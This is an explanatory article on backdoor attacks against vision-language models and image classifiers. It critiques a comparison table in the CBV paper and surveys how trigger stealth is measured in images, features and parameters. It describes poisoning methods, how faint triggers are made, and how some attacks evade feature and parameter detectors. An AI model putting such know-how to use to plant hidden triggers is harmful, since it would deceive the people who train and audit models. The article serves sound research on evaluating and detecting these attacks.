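# Comparing backdoor attacks on vision-language models by stealth, labels, training access and target model

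## What a backdoor attack is, and how papers tabulate them

A backdoor attack makes a machine-learning model behave normally until a chosen signal, called the trigger, appears in its input. The model then produces what the attacker wants. The trigger can be a sticker on an object, a faint pattern over a whole image, or a particular word in a question. Research on these attacks began in 2017 with image classifiers, which assign each picture to one class from a fixed list. It has since moved to vision-language models (VLMs), which match images with text or generate text about an image.

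Papers that propose a new attack often compare it with earlier ones in a table, with a row for each attack, a column for each property, and a tick or a cross in each cell. *CBV* (Guo and colleagues, 2026), a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, has a typical table that compares twelve attacks on four properties. Only the attack it introduces, also named CBV, has a tick in all four columns. The significance of this depends on how the columns are defined, and some of them rest on distinctions that are easy to blur.

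### One attack, from training to use

Suppose a VLM is captioning a photograph of three people around a dining table, and it describes three people enjoying a meal. If someone adds a faint pattern to the photograph, the model describes three dogs instead, though the rest of the caption still fits the picture. Guo and colleagues planted this substitution, "dog" for any human, in four VLMs. The models still write ordinary captions for photographs without the pattern.

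In their scenario, the attacker puts a dataset on a public repository and never touches the model. Somebody else downloads the dataset and trains a model on it, which implants the backdoor. A poisoned sample is a training example that the attacker has altered or added. The poisoning rate is the share of poisoned samples in the training data, or m/N for m poisoned samples in a set of N examples. Guo and colleagues used 5% by default. What counts as a high rate depends on the kind of model. *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (2025) reports that attacks on classifiers that learn from labelled images generally need 1% to 10%, while 0.01% was enough for CLIP, a widely used model that learns to match images to captions. In a training set of three million pairs, 0.01% is 300 pairs.

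A triggered input is an input that carries the trigger, shown to the model after training to set off the backdoor. In the oldest attacks, poisoned samples and triggered inputs look alike, but they can differ. In *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash, 2019), for example, the poisoned samples are correctly labelled images with no visible trigger, altered so slightly that a person sees nothing odd. The trigger is a small coloured square that the attacker shows only once the model is in use. The square covered less than 2% of the image and never appeared in the victim classifier's training data, yet it cut the classifier's accuracy on unseen images from 98% to 40%.

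Sometimes the training image and the image that later activates the backdoor differ only in how much the attack changes them. In *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints*, Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues (2026) measured ten attacks on image classifiers and found that one, Narcissus, changes its training images less than the activating ones. So if a paper describes its trigger as invisible, the reader has to find out which of the two images the word applies to.

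Each image in a classifier's training data has a class label, while each image in a VLM's has a caption, or a question with an answer. A poisoned sample is dirty-label if its label or text mismatches the image, as when a photograph of a person has a caption about a dog, and clean-label if there is no mismatch. Attackers would like to avoid dirty-label samples because anyone who compares the image and text can catch them. However, the image in a clean-label sample already contains everything needed to justify its label, so the trigger has to compete with real features during training, as *Checkerboard* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) explains. The exact definition of clean-label is disputed. It can mean that the attacker did not change the label or that the label fits the image, which are nearly equivalent for a classifier but can differ when the label is a whole sentence.

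Attacks also differ in attacker access, meaning what the attacker controls. Some attackers control only the data, like the one in the captioning example. Others run the training procedure themselves or edit the model's weights, the numbers that training produces. In their survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025) note that an attacker who tampers with a published model's weights may leave no clear sign in any training data, so a defender searching for poisoned samples would find nothing.

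### What researchers measure

Attack papers tend to list the same three goals for an attacker. *FreqDoor* (2026), an attack on VLMs, gives them as follows: the attack should be effective, the model should stay useful on ordinary inputs, and the attack should be stealthy. The first two goals have standard measures.

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs on which the model gives the attacker's output. If f is the model, T(x) the input x with the trigger added, and t the attacker's target, then Abbasi and colleagues write it as

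ASR = Pr[ f(T(x)) = t ],

with x drawn from the test data. This suits a classifier, which gives one answer per image. A caption can be right or wrong in many ways, so Guo and colleagues count a triggered image as a success whenever the target word appears anywhere in the output. If 86 captions out of 100 mention a dog, the ASR is 86%.

A model that mentioned dogs in every caption would score 100% by that rule even though its output didn't depend on a trigger. The false activation rate, which catches such cases, is the share of inputs without the trigger on which the model gives the attacker's output, or Pr[ f(x) = t ] in the same notation. *Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Models with Stealthy Semantic Manipulation* (2025) reports this rate for a trigger that is a clash between text and image, such as a mention of red beside a picture of a white curtain. When the text matched the image,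 which should not activate the backdoor, the attacker's output appeared less than 0.5% of the time in most tests.

Clean performance is the model's score on ordinary inputs. For a classifier, this is accuracy. For a VLM, it is either accuracy in answering questions or a score for how closely its captions resemble human-written ones. Abbasi and colleagues recommend reporting clean accuracy after the attack minus clean accuracy before it. This difference isolates the attack's effect only if the "before" figure comes from a matched clean baseline, which is a model trained in the same way on the same data without the poison. With any other baseline, part of the difference may come from a longer training run or a better dataset.

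Stealth has no such agreed measure. Tajalli and colleagues treat stealth as unobservable, since no finite set of tests covers every way someone might look for a backdoor. They instead look for footprints, the measurable traces a backdoor leaves, in the input, the model's internal features and its parameters. They measure how much the trigger changes the image, whether triggered and ordinary images fall into separate clusters in the features, and whether the backdoor sits in a few unusually sensitive units. In their tests, the attacks that left little trace in one place often left a large one in another.

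### From a sticker on a stop sign to VLMs

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) began the study of backdoor attacks. Training a large neural network is expensive, so many users pay someone else to do it or download a finished model and adapt it. In *BadNets*, the attacker is the supplier of the model. Before accepting the model, the user tests it on held-back images and rejects it if its accuracy falls below a set threshold. A backdoored model can pass this test because none of the held-back images contains the trigger. In the best-known demonstration, a classifier for American street signs mistook a stop sign with a sticker on it for a speed limit sign. Adding a backdoor triggered by a yellow Post-it note lowered the classifier's accuracy on clean images by less than one percentage point. After the network was retrained to recognise Swedish signs, it still performed 25% worse on average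 when the trigger was present.

*BadNets* allowed the attacker to add training samples with any label, change settings such as the learning rate, and write the final weights by hand, although its experiments relied mainly on poisoned samples. *Sleeper Agent* (Souri, Fowl and colleagues, 2021) points out two obvious flaws in these samples, which are that the images are mislabeled and that they contain a visible trigger.

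Later attacks tried to fix both flaws, the visible trigger and the wrong label. Some researchers made the trigger harder to see by blending it into the image, imitating natural reflections, or, in an attack named WaNet, warping the image slightly. These changes don't fix a wrong label. In *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) argued that blatantly mislabelled samples would reveal the attack to any human inspector, so they built poisoned samples whose labels fit. They made those images hard to classify from their real features so that the model would come to depend on the trigger instead. The hidden-trigger attack of Saha and colleagues removed both flaws from the training images, but it assumed that the victim only fine-tunes an existing network. Souri and colleagues extended hidden triggers to networks that the victim trains from scratch.

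Backdoor research began to move to models that combine images and text in 2021. Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, attacked CLIP-type models trained on captioned images from the internet, and none of their models lost a statistically significant amount of accuracy on clean images. *Dual-Key Multimodal Backdoors for Visual Question Answering* (2021) uses a two-part trigger, a small patch in the image and a token in the question, and the backdoor is meant to activate only when both are present. The model learned the question token much more easily than the patch, and without precautions it came to rely on the token and ignore the patch. Attacks on models that write free text about an image came somewhat later. TrojVLM (2024), one of the early ones, inserts a fixed piece of text into an otherwise accurate caption. Lyu (2025), a dissertation by TrojVLM's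 first author titled *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models*, describes it alongside a follow-up, VLOOD, and stresses that neither needs the model's original training data.

By then the attacks no longer shared the same assumptions. *BackdoorVLM* (2025), a benchmark for these attacks, criticises earlier work for threat models that are "highly heterogeneous, and often incomparable". Some attackers only supply data, while others run the whole training process and release the compromised model. A table of ticks and crosses has to describe all of these attacks with the same few columns.

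### The table in *CBV*

Five of the eleven earlier attacks in the table target VLMs: TrojVLM, BadToken, MABA, VL-Trojan and Shadowcast. The other six target classifiers. CBAVR attacks video recognition. HTBA is the hidden-trigger attack of Saha and colleagues, and SAA is Sleeper Agent. Narcissus is the attack with the weaker training-time trigger. GB stands for "generalization bound", the theory behind that attack, and IP stands for Invisible Poison. A tick means the attack has the property.

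| Attack | Trigger stealthiness | Clean-label | No training manipulation | Targeting VLMs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrojVLM | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ |
| BadToken | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ |
| MABA | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ |
| VL-Trojan | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Shadowcast | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ |
| CBAVR | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ |
| Narcissus | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ |
| HTBA | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ |
| SAA | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ |
| GB | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ |
| IP | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ |
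| CBV | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |

Guo and colleagues judged what to put in each cell, and some of their judgements are open to dispute. For instance, *BackdoorVLM* puts TrojVLM among the attacks that control the entire training pipeline, which is hard to reconcile with TrojVLM's tick in the third column. But one can study the table's structure before arguing over individual cells.

The headings are all worded so that a tick marks a property an attacker would prefer, which is why one of them is the negative phrase "No training manipulation". The "Targeting VLMs" column, however, records scope. Narcissus has a cross there because it was not designed to target VLMs, but that cross looks the same as the cross for a visible trigger.

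Four columns of ticks and crosses allow 2⁴ = 16 patterns. Only six occur:

| Trigger stealthiness | Clean-label | No training manipulation | Targeting VLMs | Attacks with this pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | TrojVLM, MABA, VL-Trojan |
| ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | BadToken |
| ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | Shadowcast |
| ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | CBAVR, HTBA |
| ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | Narcissus, SAA, GB, IP |
| ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | CBV |

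The third column barely distinguishes the attacks, since eleven of the twelve have a tick in it and only BadToken does not. Without the column, BadToken would join TrojVLM, MABA and VL-Trojan in a single group, and nothing else would change. The column does not help set CBV apart, but including it is still defensible because it shows that CBV does not get its other ticks by assuming a more powerful attacker.

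CBV is the only attack in the table with ticks for both "clean-label" and "targeting VLMs". Shadowcast would have the same ticks as CBV if the "clean-label" column were removed, as would Narcissus, SAA, GB and IP if "targeting VLMs" were removed instead. The trigger stealthiness column, which has six ticks and six crosses, isn't needed to distinguish CBV from the other attacks.

This happens because each of the eleven earlier attacks has a tick in exactly one of the two columns, VLMs or clean-label. The new attack's claim to novelty is therefore that it has both properties. Five of the earlier attacks are missing only one tick in the whole row. Four of them lack the tick for VLMs, and Shadowcast lacks the one for clean-label, though whether it deserves that cross depends on how clean-label is defined.

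The two columns are perfectly opposed partly because of which attacks the table includes. A dirty-label attack on a classifier would have a cross in both columns, but the table lists none, although the field began with such attacks. *BadNets* and WaNet are both of this kind, and Guo and colleagues cite them in their text but leave them out of the table. The omission is reasonable, since these attacks are further from CBV than any of the eleven listed and would not change its position as the only attack with both properties. Including them, though, would show that the two properties vary separately and that CBV is the fourth of four combinations. Without them, the table suggests that an attacker had to choose between the two properties.

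Guo and colleagues' table serves its purpose, which is to show a combination of properties that none of the listed attacks has. According to their abstract, existing attacks on VLMs change the text as well as the image, and the resulting mismatch makes the poisoned samples easy to detect. Attacks that avoid this mismatch already existed for classifiers. The table doesn't rank attacks by strength, and the success rates are in separate tables. When Guo and colleagues ran five of the six classifier attacks against VLMs, using the same setting for all five, every success rate was below 15%, while CBV's were above 80%. These results give some reason to think that the gap was a real obstacle and that the older methods can't simply be reused on VLMs, although an attack tuned separately to each model might have done better.

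But the gap exists only among the attacks in the table. *Poison Once, Control Anywhere* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) had already described a "clean-text" attack on VLMs that operate mobile phones, which alters the images in the training data but not the prompts or instructions. The table omits this attack. Whether it counts as clean-label again depends partly on the definition, but it is close enough to the supposed gap that readers would want to see it in the table.

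The choice of columns matters at least as much as the choice of rows. In May 2026, Yang and colleagues published a similar table that compares eleven clean-label attacks on three properties. The properties are whether the attacker obtains the trigger without training a model or running an optimisation, without access to data, and from an explicit formula. Their own attack, Checkerboard, is the only one with three ticks. Narcissus, HTBA, SAA, Invisible Poison and GB (which Yang and colleagues list as GenBound) appear in both tables. These five attacks have 14 of a possible 20 ticks in the table from *CBV* and none of a possible 15 in the table from *Checkerboard*.

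## Deciding whether a trigger is stealthy

The first column of the table in *CBV* is headed "Trigger stealthiness", which the caption doesn't define. Somebody might notice a backdoor attack from the poisoned samples, the triggered inputs or the model itself, and an attack can hide one of these well but leave another easy to notice. Anyone filling in or checking a cell in this column first has to decide what the attacker hides, from whom, and when.

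### What the attacker hides, from whom, and when

Poisoned samples exist before training, so anyone who downloads the dataset can look through them or run a filter for odd examples, though usually without the unaltered originals for comparison. Triggered inputs appear only once the model is in use. A guard or content moderator may see them, software may screen them, or they may go straight from a camera to the model without anyone seeing them. An auditor can examine the model at any time after training, and one who has the weights can inspect its internal features and parameters as well as its answers.

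Which of these matters most depends on the attacker's access. In *FreqDoor*, the attacker trains a VLM and distributes it. Four in ten training pairs contain the trigger and a response with the attacker's text. Anyone who read that data would probably notice, but the victims receive only the finished model, so stealth depends on the triggered inputs and the model. In *CBV*, the attacker publishes a dataset, so the poisoned samples are the most exposed part of the attack.

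Some attackers deliberately leave the trigger visible at one stage. Saha and colleagues hide theirs "at only the poisoning time" because they think that, during an attack, making the trigger easy to apply matters more than hiding it. Pasting a small patch on an image is easier than changing many of its pixels by exact amounts.

A trigger can also be visible without being suspicious. *Clean-Label Physical Backdoor Attacks with Data Distillation* describes an employee who puts on a particular pair of sunglasses so that a face-recognition system identifies the employee as the company's chief executive. Nobody finds the sunglasses odd in that setting, though they would attract attention in a set of passport photographs. Measuring how much the image has changed therefore doesn't show whether this kind of trigger is stealthy.

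A tick in the stealth column doesn't show what is hidden, from whom, or at what stage. A complete entry would therefore be something like "poisoned images, hidden from a person who browses the dataset before training".

### Measuring the change to an image

The simplest measures compare an altered image with its original, pixel by pixel. Suppose an image has n pixel values, each between 0 and 1, and the attacker changes the i-th value by dᵢ. Then

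ℓ₁ = Σ |dᵢ|

ℓ∞ = max |dᵢ|

MSE = (1/n) Σ dᵢ²

PSNR = 10 log₁₀(1/MSE).

The first is the total change, and the second, ℓ∞, is the largest change to any single value. PSNR, the peak signal-to-noise ratio, expresses the mean squared error (MSE) in decibels (dB), and a higher PSNR means a closer copy. Attack papers often limit ℓ∞ to 16/255, which means that no pixel value may change by more than 16 on the usual scale from 0 to 255.

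These measures can disagree. Suppose that, in a greyscale image of 32 × 32 pixels (n = 1,024), one attacker turns a black 3 × 3 square white, which changes nine pixels by 1, and another shifts every pixel by 16/255, or about 0.063. The square has the smaller ℓ₁ (9 against 64), but the shift has the smaller ℓ∞ (0.063 against 1) and the higher PSNR (24.05 dB against 20.56 dB). An author could therefore make either trigger look stealthier by choosing the measure.

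Two other common measures try to come closer to what people see. SSIM, the structural similarity index, compares small windows of the two images by their brightness, contrast and pattern. For one window it is

SSIM = [(2μμ′ + c₁)(2κ + c₂)] / [(μ² + μ′² + c₁)(σ² + σ′² + c₂)],

where μ and μ′ are the mean brightnesses in the two images, σ² and σ′² the variances, κ the covariance, and c₁ and c₂ small constants that prevent division by zero. The score for the whole image is the average over its windows, and identical images score 1. Brightening a mid-grey photograph by a tenth of the full range gives a PSNR of 20 dB, slightly worse than the white square above. The SSIM stays at about 0.98, because the contrast and the pattern are intact.

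LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) passes two images through a pretrained image network and measures how much the network's internal features differ between them. Its designers fitted the feature weights to people's judgements of which images look alike. Identical images score 0, and higher scores mean a larger difference.

Tajalli and colleagues computed ten such measures for every attack in their footprint study. The following values are for Imagenette, a set of ordinary photographs in ten classes. BppAttack, which is not in the *CBV* table, reduces the number of colour levels in an image.

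| Trigger | ℓ₁ | ℓ∞ | PSNR (dB) | SSIM | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 73 | 0.879 | 26.0 | 0.981 | 0.015 |
| WaNet | 225 | 0.190 | 33.3 | 0.981 | 0.014 |
| BppAttack | 151 | 0.020 | 40.6 | 0.983 | 0.002 |
| Narcissus, training images | 1,170 | 0.063 | 24.2 | 0.861 | 0.113 |
| Narcissus, triggered inputs | 3,310 | 0.188 | 15.0 | 0.615 | 0.428 |

BadNets uses a patch that people can easily spot, whereas WaNet's slight warping is meant to be invisible. But the two have the same SSIM and almost the same LPIPS, because both scores are averages and the patch leaves most of the image untouched. Only ℓ∞ and PSNR separate them clearly, and the BadNets patch has the lowest ℓ₁ of any trigger in the table. So a high SSIM doesn't show that a person would miss the trigger. For a small patch, the largest change is a better guide to visibility than the average change.

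### Measuring traces inside the model

A classifier's second-to-last layer turns an image into a list of numbers, called its features, which the final layer uses to pick a class. If the features of poisoned images form a separate cluster, a filter can find those images even when a person can't see anything wrong with them.

The silhouette score measures this separation. For one poisoned image, let a be its average distance to the other poisoned images and b its average distance to the clean ones. The image's score is (b − a)/max(a, b), and the overall score is the average over all images, both clean and poisoned. With a = 1 and b = 4, the score is 0.75, so the image clearly belongs to a separate group. With a = 3 and b = 3.3, it is 0.09, and the two groups are hard to tell apart.

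The silhouette score can mislead when the poisoned images come from many classes. Tajalli and colleagues found that WaNet's poisoned images split into subgroups by original class. This spreads out the poisoned group as a whole and lowers its silhouette score, even if a filter could recognise each subgroup. They therefore added a measure, CDBI, that treats each original class separately. It divides the combined spread of a poisoned subgroup and the clean target class by the distance between their centres. If each has a spread of 2 and the centres are 8 apart, the result is 0.5. If the centres are only 2 apart, the result is 2. A higher value means more overlap, which makes the poisoned images harder to separate from the clean ones.

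Feature measures don't all describe the same images, so it is necessary to check which images a score refers to. The silhouette score and CDBI describe the poisoned training images. The discriminant sliced-Wasserstein distance (DSWD) measures how far triggered inputs lie from ordinary inputs along the directions that the classifier uses to tell classes apart.

CDBI values also depend on how the researcher prepares the features. Tajalli and colleagues reduced them to two dimensions before computing CDBI, using t-SNE, a method that involves chance and does not preserve distances. Repeating this step changed the CDBI values by 12% to 14%. On two of the three datasets they checked, the ranking of attacks correlated only moderately with the ranking from the full features (0.52 and 0.53). It therefore makes little sense to compare such values across papers.

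Parameter measures look for the part of the network that carries the backdoor. An image classifier of the usual convolutional kind has many channels, each of which responds to some pattern. One measure, UCLC, is an upper limit on how strongly a channel can amplify a change in its input. Another, TAC, is the average change in a channel's activation when the trigger is added:

TAC = E‖a(T(x)) − a(x)‖,

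where a(x) is the channel's activation for the image x and T(x) is the same image with the trigger. A channel can amplify strongly without reacting to the trigger, or react to the trigger without affecting the answer. Tajalli and colleagues therefore also multiply the two ideas together in a measure called TUP. It divides a channel's TAC by the same quantity in a clean model, so that a large trigger doesn't score highly merely for being large, and then multiplies by the UCLC.

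DFBA, an attack that edits a finished model, places the backdoor in a single channel per layer and leaves a conspicuous parameter footprint. On the CIFAR-10 image dataset, its UCLC was 17.8, compared with 6.1 for a clean model. Grond, an attack designed to spread the backdoor across channels, had a UCLC of 3.6. The study counts this as a small footprint, although an auditor who knew what clean models look like might also notice a value so far below theirs.

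In practice, a defender can't compute most of these measures. According to Tajalli and colleagues, only UCLC can be computed from the weights alone. All the others need clean data together with either the trigger or the poisoned samples, which are what a defender is trying to find. The measures suit a researcher comparing known attacks. A small value doesn't show that an attack would escape a defender, who may be looking for something else.

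### What the footprint study found

If all these numbers measured a single property, stealth, they would rank attacks in roughly the same order. Tajalli and colleagues tested this with ten attacks on four datasets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Tiny-ImageNet and Imagenette. Five attacks only poison data, four also control training, and the tenth, DFBA, changes a trained model. The study covers three architectures, but the main analysis uses ResNet18, a common image classifier and the only one of the three for which they had all ten attacks.

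They trained nine of the attacks at two poisoning rates, usually 5% and 0.3%, on each of the four datasets. DFBA has no poisoning rate, so it contributes one model per dataset. This gives 9 × 4 × 2 + 4 = 76 configurations. For each one they computed ten input measures, three feature measures and three parameter measures, adjusted so that a larger number always meant a larger footprint. They then calculated the rank correlation between every pair of measures, which is +1 if the two measures put the configurations in the same order, −1 if they put them in opposite orders, and near 0 if the orders are unrelated.

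| Measures compared | Average within each dataset | All datasets pooled | 95% interval for the pooled value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input with input | +0.69 | +0.66 | 0.43 to 0.80 |
| Feature with feature | +0.61 | +0.57 | 0.42 to 0.65 |
| Parameter with parameter | +0.50 | +0.27 | −0.04 to 0.52 |
| Input with feature | −0.09 | −0.11 | −0.41 to 0.24 |
| Input with parameter | −0.28 | −0.24 | −0.41 to 0.07 |
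| Feature with parameter | +0.42 | +0.35 | 0.20 to 0.49 |

Stealth measures of the same kind mostly agree. However, the size of a trigger's change to the image is almost no help in predicting its footprint in the features, and triggers that change the image less tend, if anything, to have a larger footprint in the parameters.

The intervals are wide because the 76 configurations are not independent. For example, eight BadNets configurations share the same trigger and code. Tajalli and colleagues allowed for this by repeatedly drawing ten whole attacks at random, with replacement, and recalculating each time. The intervals for both input–feature and input–parameter agreement include zero. The study's title contrasts quiet triggers with loud footprints, which suggests a trade-off, but the averages only weakly support that as a general rule.

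The evidence that the measures aren't interchangeable is much firmer. The average correlation between measures is 0.50 higher within a space than across spaces (interval 0.28 to 0.62). Part of this gap comes from near-duplicates such as PSNR, which is MSE on another scale. Removing PSNR and the paper's own two measures, which overlap with older ones, reduces the gap to 0.35 (interval 0.09 to 0.52).

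The same pattern appears for individual attacks. Each value in the next table is an attack's average footprint percentile among the configurations on the same dataset, from 0 (smallest) to 1 (largest).

| Attack | Input | Feature | Parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0.37 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| Blend | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.45 |
| WaNet | 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| BppAttack | 0.15 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| Adap-Patch | 0.57 | 0.23 | 0.52 |
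| Adap-Blend | 0.69 | 0.34 | 0.40 |
| Narcissus | 0.89 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| Grond | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| DFST | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.52 |
| DFBA | 0.27 | 1.00 | 0.91 |

BppAttack has the smallest footprint in the input, Adap-Patch in the features and Grond in the parameters. Adap-Patch and Grond rank first because they were designed to reduce those footprints. Narcissus has the largest input footprint of all ten attacks, although *CBV* marks its trigger as stealthy. BadNets, which uses a visible patch, has one of the smaller input footprints, which again shows that these averages are only loosely related to what a person would notice.

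All ten attacks target classifiers, so the study doesn't show how large the correlations would be for VLMs. *FreqDoor* gives one indication that the general point carries over. Its trigger changes selected frequencies in an image and is meant to be invisible. A detector that looks for abnormal patterns in a model's features scored 0.990 against it on the VLM BLIP-2 and 0.578 on another VLM, LLaVA, where 1 is perfect detection and 0.5 is guessing. On both models, the attack succeeded on more than 98% of triggered images from one captioning dataset. The trigger is equally faint in both cases, so how well it evades this detector depends on the model as well as the attack.

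### Why a failed backdoor looks stealthy

Feature and parameter measures capture how differently a model processes triggered and ordinary inputs. A model that never learned the backdoor processes them alike, so a failed attack can get an excellent stealth score.

In the study by Tajalli and colleagues, BppAttack on Imagenette had an ASR of 73.6%, a DSWD of 1.34 and a TAC of 59.2 at a poisoning rate of 5%. At 0.3%, the DSWD fell to 0.040 and the TAC to 0.394, the lowest values of any attack on that dataset. They were this low because the model had hardly any backdoor in it, as its ASR of 1.02% shows.

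The effect also appears between runs that differ only in their random seed. When the same researchers trained WaNet on CIFAR-10 with five seeds, its ASR ranged from 63.6% to 99.8%. TUP was 5.5 and 6.6 in the two runs with the weakest backdoors, and 8.9 to 9.6 in the other three. Someone who trained the model only once and got a weak run would have reported a stealthier attack.

To see whether failures explained their main results, Tajalli and colleagues repeated the rankings using only configurations that reached a minimum ASR. A threshold of 60% left 61 of the 76, and a threshold of 80% left 51. The stealthiest attack in each space stayed the same. At 80%, however, Adap-Patch and Grond had only one configuration left each, so the researchers retrained each attack 14 more times with different seeds and target classes. All 15 Adap-Patch runs had lower silhouette scores than any of 28 models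 with four other attacks, and all 15 Grond runs likewise had lower TUP values. On DSWD and TAC, both attacks overlapped with the others.

A stealth score should be reported with an ASR from the same trained model. The older classifier attacks that Guo and colleagues ran on VLMs all had an ASR below 15%. The internal footprints of those VLMs would probably look very small if someone measured them, but this wouldn't show that the attacks were stealthy, because they rarely worked.

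Measures of the image alone don't have this problem, because the trigger changes the picture by the same amount whether or not the model has learned it. They have a related problem, because making the change fainter can weaken the attack. With 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, *Sleeper Agent* reports an ASR of 85% when pixel values in the poisoned images may move by up to 16/255. The ASR falls to 63% at 12/255 and 37% at 8/255. Pictures made at 8/255 therefore don't show how visible the changes are in the attack that reaches 85%.

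How much a tighter limit weakens an attack depends on the attack and the setting. Saha and colleagues halved the same limit in experiments where the victim retrains only the last layer of an existing network, and saw almost no effect. The classifier's accuracy on images with the patch was 44% at the wider limit and 46% at the tighter one.

### Three cells that depend on timing

Narcissus shows the gap between training and use most clearly. On CIFAR-10, Tajalli and colleagues measured an SSIM of 0.818 for its training images and 0.532 for its triggered inputs. The attacker makes the pattern three times as strong in use, which raises the largest change to a pixel value from 0.063 to 0.188.

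The SSIM also falls on the other three datasets, and nearly every other measure worsens too. The exception is LPIPS on CIFAR-10, which improves from 0.0545 to 0.0343 and is hard to reconcile with the other results. Narcissus could reasonably get a tick for the stealth of its training images, but its triggered inputs have the lowest SSIM of any attack in the study on this dataset.

The hidden-trigger attack of Saha and colleagues (HTBA) and Sleeper Agent (SAA) differ even more between training and use, because both keep the patch out of the training images. HTBA changes each pixel value in its poisoned images by at most 16 out of 255, but in use it adds a 30 × 30 pixel patch to a 224 × 224 image. *Sleeper Agent* sets the same limit for its poisoned images and describes its trigger in use as "a small, colorful patch".

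| Attack | Cell in *CBV* | Poisoned images | Triggered inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| HTBA | ✗ | No patch, changes below 16/255 | Visible coloured patch |
| SAA | ✓ | No patch, changes up to 16/255 | Visible coloured patch |
| Narcissus | ✓ | Faint pattern | Same pattern, three times as strong |

HTBA has a cross for trigger stealthiness and SAA has a tick, but judging both attacks at the same stage would give them the same mark: a tick for poisoned images or a cross for triggered inputs. Dao and colleagues, who had no stake in this table, also group the two as "hidden-trigger" attacks. They put Narcissus in another class, where the attacker designs a trigger pattern for use in both stages.

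The text of *CBV* suggests where the mismatch came from. In explaining its choice of trigger, *CBV* lists Sleeper Agent and Narcissus as earlier clean-label attacks that use Gaussian noise, and HTBA and CBAVR, the attack on video recognition, as ones that use fixed image patches. In the table, Sleeper Agent and Narcissus have ticks, while HTBA and CBAVR have crosses. Guo and colleagues may therefore have judged stealth by the triggered input, marking noise as stealthy and patches as visible. That rule would be workable, but Sleeper Agent's trigger is a patch, so its tick would have to become a cross.

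Reading the stealthiness column as a judgement of poisoned images creates a different problem, because the column then conflicts with a figure in *CBV*. The figure shows poisoned images from HTBA, Narcissus and Shadowcast as examples of earlier work with visible noise that makes them "conspicuous and easy to detect", but the table a page later gives Narcissus and Shadowcast ticks for stealthiness. Changing Sleeper Agent's cell would still leave CBV as the only attack with four ticks, but it would affect how far readers can rely on the column to separate the older attacks.

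### CBV's own tick

CBV makes its poisoned images with a diffusion model, which generates images by starting from noise and removing it step by step. It repaints only the region of a photograph that matters most for recognising what the photograph shows, and steers the repainting so that the result shares features with a triggered image. The trigger is a separate, single pattern that the attacker adds to any image once the attacked vision-language model is in use.

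*CBV* measures how similar the repainted training images are to their originals. When the attack repaints one region of each photograph, the images have an average SSIM of 0.7139 and an LPIPS of 23.78%, or about 0.238 on the usual scale. When it repaints the whole photograph, the SSIM falls to 0.5511 and the LPIPS rises to 26.52%. Restricting the repainting to one region therefore keeps the images closer to their originals.

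CBV's poisoned images are still not very close to their originals. Their average PSNR is between 22.8 and 24.0 dB across four ways of choosing the region. HTBA and Sleeper Agent limit the change in each pixel value to 16/255, which keeps the PSNR at 24.05 dB or higher even if every pixel changes by the full amount, as in the worked example above. By this measure, any image within that limit is closer to its original than CBV's poisoned images are on average.

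Guo and colleagues write that they do not try to keep the poisoned image close to the original and instead "aim to generate poisoned samples that look natural"; they report SSIM only for reference. This is sensible for their scenario, because somebody who downloads a dataset sees a photograph of a kitchen without the original beside it. If the repainted kitchen looks like an ordinary photograph, it doesn't matter that a cupboard has changed shape. Faint noise on a plain wall might still look wrong, even though it changes far less of the image. Dao and colleagues similarly found that, on faces, a strict limit on pixel changes often left visible noise, so they replaced it with a softer penalty that also discourages abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels.

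However, the paper isn't consistent on this. Its list of the attacker's goals requires poisoned samples to stay "visually similar to clean ones", and its formal objective limits the visual distance from the original. An appendix cites high LPIPS and SSIM across different numbers of generation steps as evidence that the images closely match their originals, but a high LPIPS indicates that they differ.

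SSIM, LPIPS and PSNR can't confirm a claim that the images look natural, because all three measure closeness to the original. The remaining evidence in *CBV* is a set of example pictures beside pictures from other attacks. *CBV* gives no SSIM or LPIPS values for those attacks, so readers can't check the comparison even with the paper's own measures. The pictures may also put the older attacks at a disadvantage. Guo and colleagues ran them all with a "perturbation rate" of 0.1, a term they don't explain. If it is the limit on pixel changes, it equals about 25/255, which is looser than the 16/255 in the original HTBA and Sleeper Agent papers and would make the noise easier to see.

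The column is about trigger stealthiness, but none of this evidence concerns the trigger. The paper calls the pattern imperceptible and describes a limit on its strength, but reports no SSIM, LPIPS or PSNR for triggered inputs. One of its experiments shows that the trigger's stealthiness is separate from how the poisoned images look. Guo and colleagues replaced the faint pattern with a patch and still got an ASR of 78% on captions, compared with 84% for the pattern. With a patch, CBV would have natural-looking training images but a visible trigger at inference, the same combination for which HTBA received a cross.

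It would be fairer to record in CBV's entries that its poisoned images look natural in the published examples but are not especially close to their originals, and that nobody has reported how visible its triggered inputs are.

### Testing stealth on people

The direct way to test whether an attack gets past human inspectors is to try it on them. The papers behind these cells mostly rely on assertion instead. Saha and colleagues call their poisoning "almost impossible to detect by manual inspection" because the images look close to the originals, but they report no trial with inspectors. *CBV* has no such trial either, although avoiding human inspection is one of its stated goals.

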